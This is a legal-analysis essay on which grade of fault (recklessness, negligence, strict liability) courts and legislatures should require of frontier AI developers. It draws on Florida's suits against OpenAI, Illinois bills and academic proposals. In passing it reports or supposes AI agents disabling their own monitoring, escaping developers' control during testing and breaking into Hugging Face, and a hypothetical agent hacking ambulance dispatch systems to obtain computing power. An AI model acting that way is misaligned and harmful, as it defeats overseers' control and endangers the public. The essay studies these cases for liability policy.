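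If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer would have trouble calling this unforeseeable. Amodei and Zuckerberg have named biological attacks or "biorisk" as a danger. The dispute would probably be about how good the developer's safeguards were and how much the model had added to what the terrorist could have learned elsewhere.

### Whose mind counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it what certain people in it knew and did. Under the Code, a company is generally guilty of a serious offence only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated it. American federal courts can convict a company even for what an ordinary employee did on the job, if the employee acted at least partly to benefit the company.

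Altman and Amodei are senior enough. But senior people may know only about the danger in general, while the people who know about a particular model are junior. Suppose a tester discovers that a model can switch off its own monitoring. A manager in another department arranges for the next trial to run with live internet access. The chief executive believes AI may destroy humanity but has heard about neither the discovery nor the trial. Nobody in the company knows that this trial is dangerous.

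In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court treated a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. By that rule the developer knew everything relevant. But the bank's offence was failing to report large cash withdrawals, which depended on knowing facts. Consciously disregarding a danger seems to require someone to have put the facts together. If no one had, the company would be negligent, perhaps grossly so, for letting its departments work without talking to each other. If the chief executive had arranged for test results not to reach her, she would be closer to Hana, who refused to have her boiler tested.

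Florida's investigators are trying to find out who at OpenAI knew what. They subpoenaed organisation charts of the company's leadership for three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's policies on users who threaten to hurt people. News From The States reports that Florida wanted to know which staff had designed and enforced those policies. The state's civil suit avoids part of the problem of identifying who knew what by naming Altman as a defendant and alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, so the court could examine his knowledge directly.

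### The suit against five developers

The four nonprofits are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. This is a civil case, in which they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, and Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they object to:

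- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also argue that all this is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers conduct endangering the health or property of the public. To show that they themselves are affected, they say they have had to divert resources from other work.

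The complaint about hacking has the firmest basis, because it concerns things that have already happened. A judge could more easily order a company to keep its agents off the internet during tests than forbid a whole line of research because of what it might lead to. An order against five companies would also leave every other developer in the world free to continue.

CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* summarises the allegation as knowingly creating a technology that poses catastrophic risks. But a court can stop a nuisance without finding that anybody was reckless, so awareness matters less in the nonprofits' case than it would in a prosecution. The executives' statements have to serve mainly as evidence that the danger is real. They are not ideal for that, because an executive's opinion is much stronger proof of what the executive believes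 than of what will happen.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November none of them had filed a defence and no court had ruled.

### Florida's civil suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the July hacking incident, and most of its complaint concerns children, suicide, violence and misleading advertising. Its ten claims range from strict liability for a defective product to fraud. For gross negligence, the state alleges "conscious disregard" of the consequences, which is the language of recklessness. It also alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger. That wording means Florida can win on this point without proving that anyone actually noticed the danger.

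The word "willful" can also mislead. Florida's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, but counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A court could therefore find OpenAI's violations willful even if nobody at the company had seen the problem.

Florida alleges that Altman and OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing that it could, by their own account, contribute to the end of humanity. This allegation appears under the defective product claim, where a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The gross negligence claim instead lists addiction, cognitive decline, suicide and violence, which are easier to prove because the state can point to people it says have suffered them.

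OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT. The state argued that the defendants had themselves endorsed restraint and asked the government to "tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

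This argument is incomplete, because someone can want every company to slow down without wanting to be the only one that has to, just as a driver may vote for a lower speed limit and still keep up with the traffic. OpenAI gave a similar reply, that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had also paused training of its most capable models, and said it would resume only once additional safeguards were in place. The request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (International Business Times, 2026) reports allegations that the company failed to control systems capable of deception and unauthorised cyberattacks.

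### Prosecuting before anyone is hurt

Endangerment offences seem to fit this situation because they require no injury, but the danger might be hard to prove. Prosecutors mostly use these offences against people who fire guns near houses or race through traffic, which are known to be dangerous because they have killed people before. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so a prosecutor would have to prove the danger through experts, and the defence could call other experts who think it negligible. Their disagreement alone might leave a reasonable doubt.

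Prosecutors would also have to identify a particular act. This is harder than with a car chase, which has a beginning and an end, because a developer trains a model for months, tests it, releases it and keeps changing it. A charge of "developing AI" would cover thousands of people without identifying any one decision. Courts have not settled how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as substantial, so a company could also argue that it had no fair warning that its conduct was criminal.

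Some states, including California, where several of the largest developers are based, have no general crime of reckless endangerment. Florida punishes exposing someone to injury through "culpable negligence", but only as a minor misdemeanour. Where the Code's version applies, the ordinary maximum is a year in prison, which gives prosecutors little reason to take on what would be an exceptionally complicated trial.

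A narrower charge would be more likely to succeed. Suppose a company's AI agents had broken into a hospital's network during a test, and the company repeated the test the next week with the same internet connection. Jurors could easily identify the act, the danger and the neglected precaution without having to decide whether AI might end the world.

### Juniper's next model

Ines runs Juniper, a hypothetical AI developer. She has said in interviews that AI has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Her company has finished a new model that should save about one life a week through better medical research. She believes her staff's estimate that releasing it now carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Two weeks of testing by outside experts would cost $2 million and cut that chance by four-fifths.

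| Decision | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths from disaster | Cost of the extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | None |
| Test, then release | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | $2 million, and about 2 lives lost to delay |
| Never release | None | 0 | About 52 lives a year |

A rival is about to launch a similar model, and Ines expects the delay to cost Juniper $300 million in profit. She releases the model without the test, and nothing goes wrong.

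Her decisions turned out well, but judged by their expected results, she was right to release the model and wrong to skip the test. If a life is valued at $10 million, the test would have cost $22 million and prevented $80 million of expected harm. The $300 million Juniper would have lost doesn't count as a cost of the test, because its rival would have earned most of that money. If Juniper could count its own lost profit, the Hand formula would excuse skipping the test. Ripstein's objection to weighing a particular defendant's gains applies here. None of these calculations uses her 25% estimate.

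Posner would compare the cost of the test with the harm it would have prevented. The cost was about a quarter of the harm, so skipping the test was clearly negligent, but the gap may not be large enough for a criminal penalty. Yet tort law could not have deterred her. If Juniper is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can pay for a million deaths, so the test would reduce its expected payment by only $800,000, less than the test costs. An economist would therefore want to fine the company for the risk itself.

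Comparing people in pairs, as Atiq suggests, gives almost no guidance. The danger costs each person about a cent when spread over eight billion people, so the judgment has to rest on the totals.

Alexander and Ferzan would find Ines culpable from the moment of the release, since she believed the risk existed and took it for market share. Under the Code, she was aware of the risk and had no good reason not to reduce it. A jury could still acquit her if it required a higher probability of disaster, or if it thought skipping such a test was normal in her industry. A court applying German law might accept that she seriously trusted that no disaster would occur, partly because a disaster would have destroyed Juniper too.

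The result of Yaffe's test depends on how much of Juniper's profit counts as a benefit to Ines. If all of it counts, she gained $302 million by imposing $80 million of expected harm, and even someone who cared about strangers as much as herself might have done that. If she owns 1% of the company and only her share counts, she gained about $3 million, and her choice shows that she gives strangers less than 4% of the weight she gives herself.

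The rival's chief executive, Ivo, releases an equally dangerous model without the test. He has never spoken publicly about catastrophe, and he told his staff not to estimate the risk. If he honestly thinks his model is harmless, Alexander and Ferzan would not blame him for the release. Hart would, because Ivo was able to ask about the risk. If jurors concluded that he forbade the estimate because he expected it to show a high risk, they could find him as reckless as Ines.

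## Which grade of fault the law should require of AI developers

If Juniper's model kills people, their families can win damages without proving that Ines was reckless. American tort law already makes developers pay for physical harm they cause through ordinary carelessness. In 2026 legislators, academics and campaigners proposed changing that rule in opposite directions. One Illinois bill would have excused developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, while a campaign group wanted developers to pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful. Others proposed creating a new crime. The right grade of fault may be different for damages and for punishment, because damages mainly shift the loss from the victims to the developer, while a conviction also condemns the developer.

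### Liability only for recklessness

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in the Illinois General Assembly as SB 3444. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer's model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

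The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, then publish a summary of its test results at release. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The protocol had to cover topics such as testing and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum standard for the precautions.

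Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Psychological research on hindsight supports a stronger case. Nobody has settled what reasonable care in training a frontier model requires. After hundreds of deaths, jurors may see negligence in a decision that was sensible at the time, and one mistaken verdict could ruin a careful company. Requiring recklessness leaves a margin for such mistakes. If choice theorists are right that blame requires awareness, it also means that developers are held liable only when they deserve blame.

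That margin comes at the victims' expense. If a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the families of the dead could recover nothing from the developer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in a highly dangerous activity. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, since reckless developers would still have had to pay, but it is hard to prove what a company's managers had in mind.

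The threshold would also have had a perverse effect. Suppose a developer's carelessness kills 99 people, and courts award $10 million for each death. Ordinary negligence law applies, so the developer owes $990 million. If one more person dies, the developer owes nothing. Concern about ruinous verdicts might justify a cap on damages, but it can't justify making a company better off when it kills more people.

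The bill also did not define "recklessly". Courts would have had to choose between the Model Penal Code's definition, which requires awareness of the risk, and the Restatement's, which does not always require it. A developer that missed an obvious danger might have been protected under the first definition but liable under the second.

The full Senate never voted on the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that senators extended its committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

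### What three states require

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced as the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have prohibited large frontier developers from using or deploying a model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It also required a yearly outside audit.

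"Unreasonable" and "foreseeable" are negligence terms, so a developer could break this rule without noticing the danger. As with an endangerment offence, nobody would have to be hurt first. But the penalty was a civil fine of at most $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general could seek. The test Ines skipped would have cost $2 million and two weeks of sales, so a fine of that size would hardly have changed her mind.

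SB 3261 provided for fines only if a company broke the bill's own rules, for example by not following its published child protection plan. It gave a harmed child's family no new right to damages, although Munis reported that it would hold developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child. The rival bills therefore addressed different questions. SB 3444 would have changed who pays victims after a disaster, while SB 3261 would have left that to existing tort law and added duties beforehand. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) page shows the bill still in a Senate committee on 15 May, a week before its deadline.

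Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, instead. Anthropic had supported it and sent representatives to the signing on 6 July, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). The text the Senate sent to the House, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It does not ban unreasonable risk. A developer that breaks these duties can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the act, but they keep any claims they already had.

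California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the two earlier laws of this kind. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the requirements and enforcement of all three laws as nearly identical. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

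None of the three laws sets a grade of fault for causing a catastrophe. A developer breaks them by failing to publish, report or keep to its framework, and a prosecutor need not show that the developer was reckless or negligent about safety. The Illinois act comes closest to a fault standard in its rule on misleading statements, which excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The legislative findings in California and New York mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the findings carry no penalty. People injured by an AI model in any of the three states therefore still have to rely mainly on the law of negligence.

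### The case for ordinary negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that courts should build on this default. Most academics who write about AI and tort law would replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2026, defends it because it covers almost any way of carelessly endangering people. He lists several routes to harm that more specialised rules would struggle to cover:

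- A developer runs a dangerous model inside its own company.
- It fails to protect a model from thieves.
- It publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it.
- It makes a special version for a particular customer.
- It carelessly gives a dangerous model to someone who should not have it, although the model works as designed.

Products liability, the law on defective goods, generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not help people hurt by a stolen model or by an agent that escaped during a company's own tests. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In a negligence claim, the question is instead whether the company took reasonable care.

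His other main argument concerns benefits that developers create but are not paid for. Suppose a model is worth $500 million to society, including $50 million of profit for its developer, and its expected harm is $100 million even with every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would leave society $400 million better off. But if the developer had to pay for all harm, it would lose $50 million on average and would not release the model. If it were liable only for negligence, it could take the precautions and release it.

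Ramakrishnan bases this defence on preventing harm and preserving benefits, though he believes the core of tort law is justice between the person who causes an injury and the person who suffers it. For risks as large as a biological catastrophe, he thinks the total effects may matter far more than this kind of justice. A person can therefore favour negligence as the rule for damages without believing that careless developers deserve blame.

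Ramakrishnan admits that the present law leaves some victims without a remedy. Negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and damage to property. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer, because the loss is purely financial. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to them sexually may also have no claim. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

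Proving carelessness can also be expensive, because the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction doctrine". Under it, if a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, the family could take the case to a jury on that fact alone, without first showing which precaution the developer had neglected. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

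This would help most when a model does something that no reasonable developer could want. It would help less if a terrorist tricked a model into answering a series of innocent-looking questions about viruses. Each answer might be what a biology student needed, so the model would not have obviously malfunctioned. The victims would have to explain to a jury what safeguards the developer should have had, which even specialists find hard to judge.

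### Paying for harm without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Weil puts frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its owner generally has to pay, however strong the cage was. Courts also apply this rule, called strict liability, to some other unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

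The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a model bill on the same principle on 24 July 2026. The Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets these thresholds, any one of which is enough:

| Kind of harm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 or more |
| Serious injuries | 500 or more |
| Property damage | $1 billion or more |
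| Critical infrastructure | Significant disruption |

The harm could reach a threshold in a single event or build up to it over twelve months. Only frontier developers would be liable, not their customers, university researchers or ordinary users, and a developer could not pass the cost to its customers by contract. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

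A developer also could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. California has already abolished that defence in civil cases, as Ramakrishnan mentions.

The Institute's most persuasive argument is that victims can't see how a company designed and tested its model, so requiring them to prove negligence may defeat good claims. Strict liability removes that requirement. It also spares jurors from deciding whether a training method was reasonable. Instead, the developer weighs the risks beforehand, knowing that it will pay for any resulting harm, and it usually knows far more about the danger than a jury would.

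The model bill also answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection about gaps, because it covers all catastrophic harm from a developer's models. It would cover a catastrophe caused by an agent that escaped during testing, even if the company had never sold the model. His objection about unpaid benefits is harder to answer. Slabe makes a similar point by comparing AI with the transport of nuclear waste. Society loses little if strict liability discourages some of that transport, because it has one narrow use, whereas a general-purpose AI model could be useful almost anywhere.

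The bill's threshold changes a careful developer's liability as suddenly as SB 3444 would have changed a careless one's. A developer whose model unavoidably kills 99 people owes nothing in negligence, but with one more death the developer owes $1 billion, at $10 million per life. At least liability rises with the number of deaths. One can also defend limiting the rule to catastrophes on the ground that smaller accidents are easier for courts to judge and for companies to insure. But the greater the harm, the less likely the developer is to be able to pay for it.

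### Losses larger than the company

If a disaster killed a million people and did $10 trillion of harm, Juniper, which is worth $100 billion, could pay only 1% of that amount. Once the harm exceeds what the company owns, each further death costs it nothing, whether the law applies strict liability or negligence.

The Future of Life Institute says frontier AI failures could be too large for any insurer to absorb. That would make damages a less reliable way to prevent them. Making several developers liable for the same harm helps only a little. If five companies worth $100 billion each had contributed to a model that caused $10 trillion in harm, they could together pay 5% of it.

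Weil has a partial solution, which is to collect the money earlier. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due to appear in 2027, he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, even if the developer was not reckless. Suppose one of Juniper's practices carries a 1-in-100 chance of a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, but Juniper's expected payment for it is only $1 million, because it would run out of money. To charge Juniper for the missing $99 million, a court would add punitive damages to the smaller accident:

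punitive damages = $99 million / 0.01 = $9.9 billion

Juniper can afford that, so the threat would work. But the award is 99 times the compensation, far above the US Supreme Court's usual limit. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. Finally, the method depends on smaller accidents happening before the catastrophe, because otherwise there is no earlier case in which to collect the award.

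Strict liability can thus charge a developer too much and too little at once. The developer is liable for all the harm a model causes even when society enjoys most of the benefits, but bankruptcy limits how much it can be made to pay. These errors may not cancel out, and a reckless company already close to bankruptcy has the least to fear from liability.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Some victims never sue. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow and former lawyer, thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He also thinks no existing crime clearly covers what happened. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several offences, but an AI system is not a legal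 person, so there is no guilty human whose conduct a court could attribute to the company.

Slabe proposes a new offence. The prosecution would have to prove that a company had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only for internal use, and that the system's conduct had caused harm above a certain threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

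Slabe takes this structure from British law. Since 2025, a large British organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or another associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He describes his version as "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". He thinks the company should have to produce the evidence about its precautions because it holds that evidence.

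Slabe considers a simpler alternative from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system like an employee, so that its conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then make no difference to its guilt, and that a court would still have to find a guilty state of mind somewhere. He also rejects criminal liability without fault, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express.

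Reversing the burden of proof also weakens the fault requirement. Suppose jurors think a developer's precautions were exactly as likely to be reasonable as unreasonable. In an ordinary negligence case the victims would lose, because they have to show that the developer was probably careless. Under Slabe's offence the same jurors would have to convict. On the question of care, it would be easier to convict the company of a crime than to make it pay damages. His offence also requires only ordinary negligence, whereas the Model Penal Code requires a gross lapse.

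These objections matter less for a company than for a person, because nobody goes to prison when a company is convicted. A legislature could also partly address them by requiring gross negligence while leaving the burden of proof on the company. The trial would still be the public examination of the company's safeguards that Slabe wants.

The threshold for harm is another difficulty, because Slabe doesn't give a figure. The damage in July was contained, so a high threshold would exclude the incident that prompted his proposal. A low one might expose companies to prosecution for ordinary software faults. The offence also depends on luck, as negligent homicide does, since a company that neglected a safeguard would face trial only if its agent did serious harm.

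### Florida's proposal

James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is investigating OpenAI over a mass shooting, proposed criminal penalties for AI companies on 8 September 2026. His plan would make any company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Courts could fine the company, order it to pay victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its business in the state.

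The grade of fault that Uthmeier's proposal would require is unclear. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that at the press conference he asked what "intentionality" there had been and how aware executives were of the crimes, which suggests he thinks knowledge matters. But the outline in the press mentions no fault requirement, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office released no full text.

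A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes give information to criminals, however good its safeguards are. If the law required no fault, every large developer could expect to be guilty of an offence, and so could a shop that merely sold access to the chatbot. The public could learn very little from a conviction about how a company had behaved. If prosecutors instead had to prove that executives knew of a particular user's plans, they would seldom succeed. Slabe's defence of reasonable precautions would be a sensible compromise. Florida's legislators are unlikely to consider a bill before their regular session begins in March 2027.

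### One disaster and three developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three hypothetical developers, each worth $100 billion. Each sells an AI agent that can work for days without supervision. A customer leaves the agent running overnight, and it runs short of computing power. To get more, it breaks into the computers that dispatch a region's ambulances. The dispatch system fails for a day, and 200 people die. If each life is valued at $10 million, the harm is $2 billion.

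The same thing happens with each developer's agent, but for different reasons:

- **Alder** was careful. It ran every test that a reasonable developer would run, including one in which the agent was short of computing power, and the agent behaved well.
- **Birch** was careless. It never thought to test what its agent would do in that situation, though a reasonable developer would have.
- **Cedar** was knowingly careless. Its engineers told the chief executive that the agent had broken into other machines during a trial and might well do so again, with deadly results. She released it anyway to beat a rival.

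In this example, all three published the required documents and kept to their own safety frameworks, which did not mention this test, and Cedar's chief executive meets the legal definition of recklessness.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444: liable only if reckless or worse | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes $2 billion |
| Ordinary negligence | Owes nothing | Owes $2 billion | Owes $2 billion, and perhaps punitive damages |
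| Strict liability under the model bill | Owes $2 billion | Owes $2 billion | Owes $2 billion |
| Slabe's offence | Not guilty if it can prove its care | Guilty | Guilty |
| State safety laws | No fine | No fine | No fine, unless it misled the public about the danger |

Strict liability is the only rule in the table under which Alder's victims receive anything from the developer. It also treats Alder and Cedar alike, although almost everyone would blame Cedar far more. This need not count against it as a rule for compensation, because the law could still use recklessness to decide whether Cedar should also pay punitive damages or face prosecution.

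SB 3444 has the opposite defect. It singles out the developer that most deserves blame, but makes Birch's victims bear the losses from Birch's carelessness. Even people who think Birch deserves no punishment could object to that. Hurd's argument that negligent people are innocent gives some support to SB 3444, but Birch's victims are innocent too, and unlike them, Birch could have run the test.

Slabe's offence does not distinguish Birch from Cedar either, since both fail to prove reasonable care. A judge could reflect the difference in the sentence. If the conviction itself is supposed to show the public what the company did wrong, a separate, more serious offence for reckless developers would do this better.

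### Whether it pays to look for dangers

Now suppose that nothing has happened yet. Each developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed agent has a 1-in-100 chance of causing the $2 billion disaster. The expected harm is therefore $2 million. An investigation would cost $500,000 and would certainly find any flaw, which the developer could then fix for $5 million. Since there is only a 10% chance of needing the fix, investigating and fixing would cost $1 million on average, so it is clearly worth doing.

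Under strict liability, the developer compares that $1 million with the $2 million it can expect to pay if it does nothing, so it investigates. What it learns can't add to its liability, because it has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk.

Under a negligence rule, whether a developer investigates depends on how often victims can prove their case. Failing to investigate is careless, but the developer pays only if the carelessness is proved in court. If victims would succeed 80% of the time, skipping the investigation has an expected cost of $1.6 million, so the developer investigates. If they would succeed only 30% of the time, the expected cost falls to $600,000, and the developer saves money by not looking. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make negligence easier to prove, which would give developers more reason to investigate.

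SB 3444 would have given developers the worst incentive. A developer that did not investigate would have been at most negligent about the flaw, so it would have owed nothing. A developer that investigated and found the flaw would have had to spend $5 million fixing it, or release the agent knowing of the danger and risk liability for recklessness. Investigating would have cost a developer $1 million on average and saved it nothing. A court might have treated a developer that strongly suspected a flaw and refused to look as reckless, as in the case of Hana's boiler, but that reasoning would not have applied to a company that had never employed anyone to raise the suspicion.

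Slabe's offence would instead encourage developers to look for dangers, because a company with no record of looking could hardly prove that it had been careful. But the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 for a developer that doesn't look, so the threat of conviction alone justifies spending $1 million on looking only if a conviction would cost the company more than $1 billion. A fine might cost less than that, but an order to withdraw the company's main model might cost more. The offence could also encourage tests meant mainly to look good in court.

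These calculations leave out reputation, ordinary decency and the fear of killing people, which also give developers reasons to look for risks. They also assume that a discovery stays within the company unless somebody sues. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of tort liability discourages developers from disclosing risks as well as investigating them. Strict liability removes only part of this problem. A developer that must pay for all harm has good reason to find flaws but little reason to publish them, since victims could use the publication to show that its model caused their injuries.

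Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that no rule about damages is enough, and that a government body or neutral experts should check beforehand that developers are investigating dangers properly. The state laws only partly require this. In Illinois, auditors will check from 2028 whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. A developer that promised the $500,000 investigation and skipped it could owe up to $1 million for a first violation, about what it had saved on average. It might owe nothing if it had never promised the investigation.
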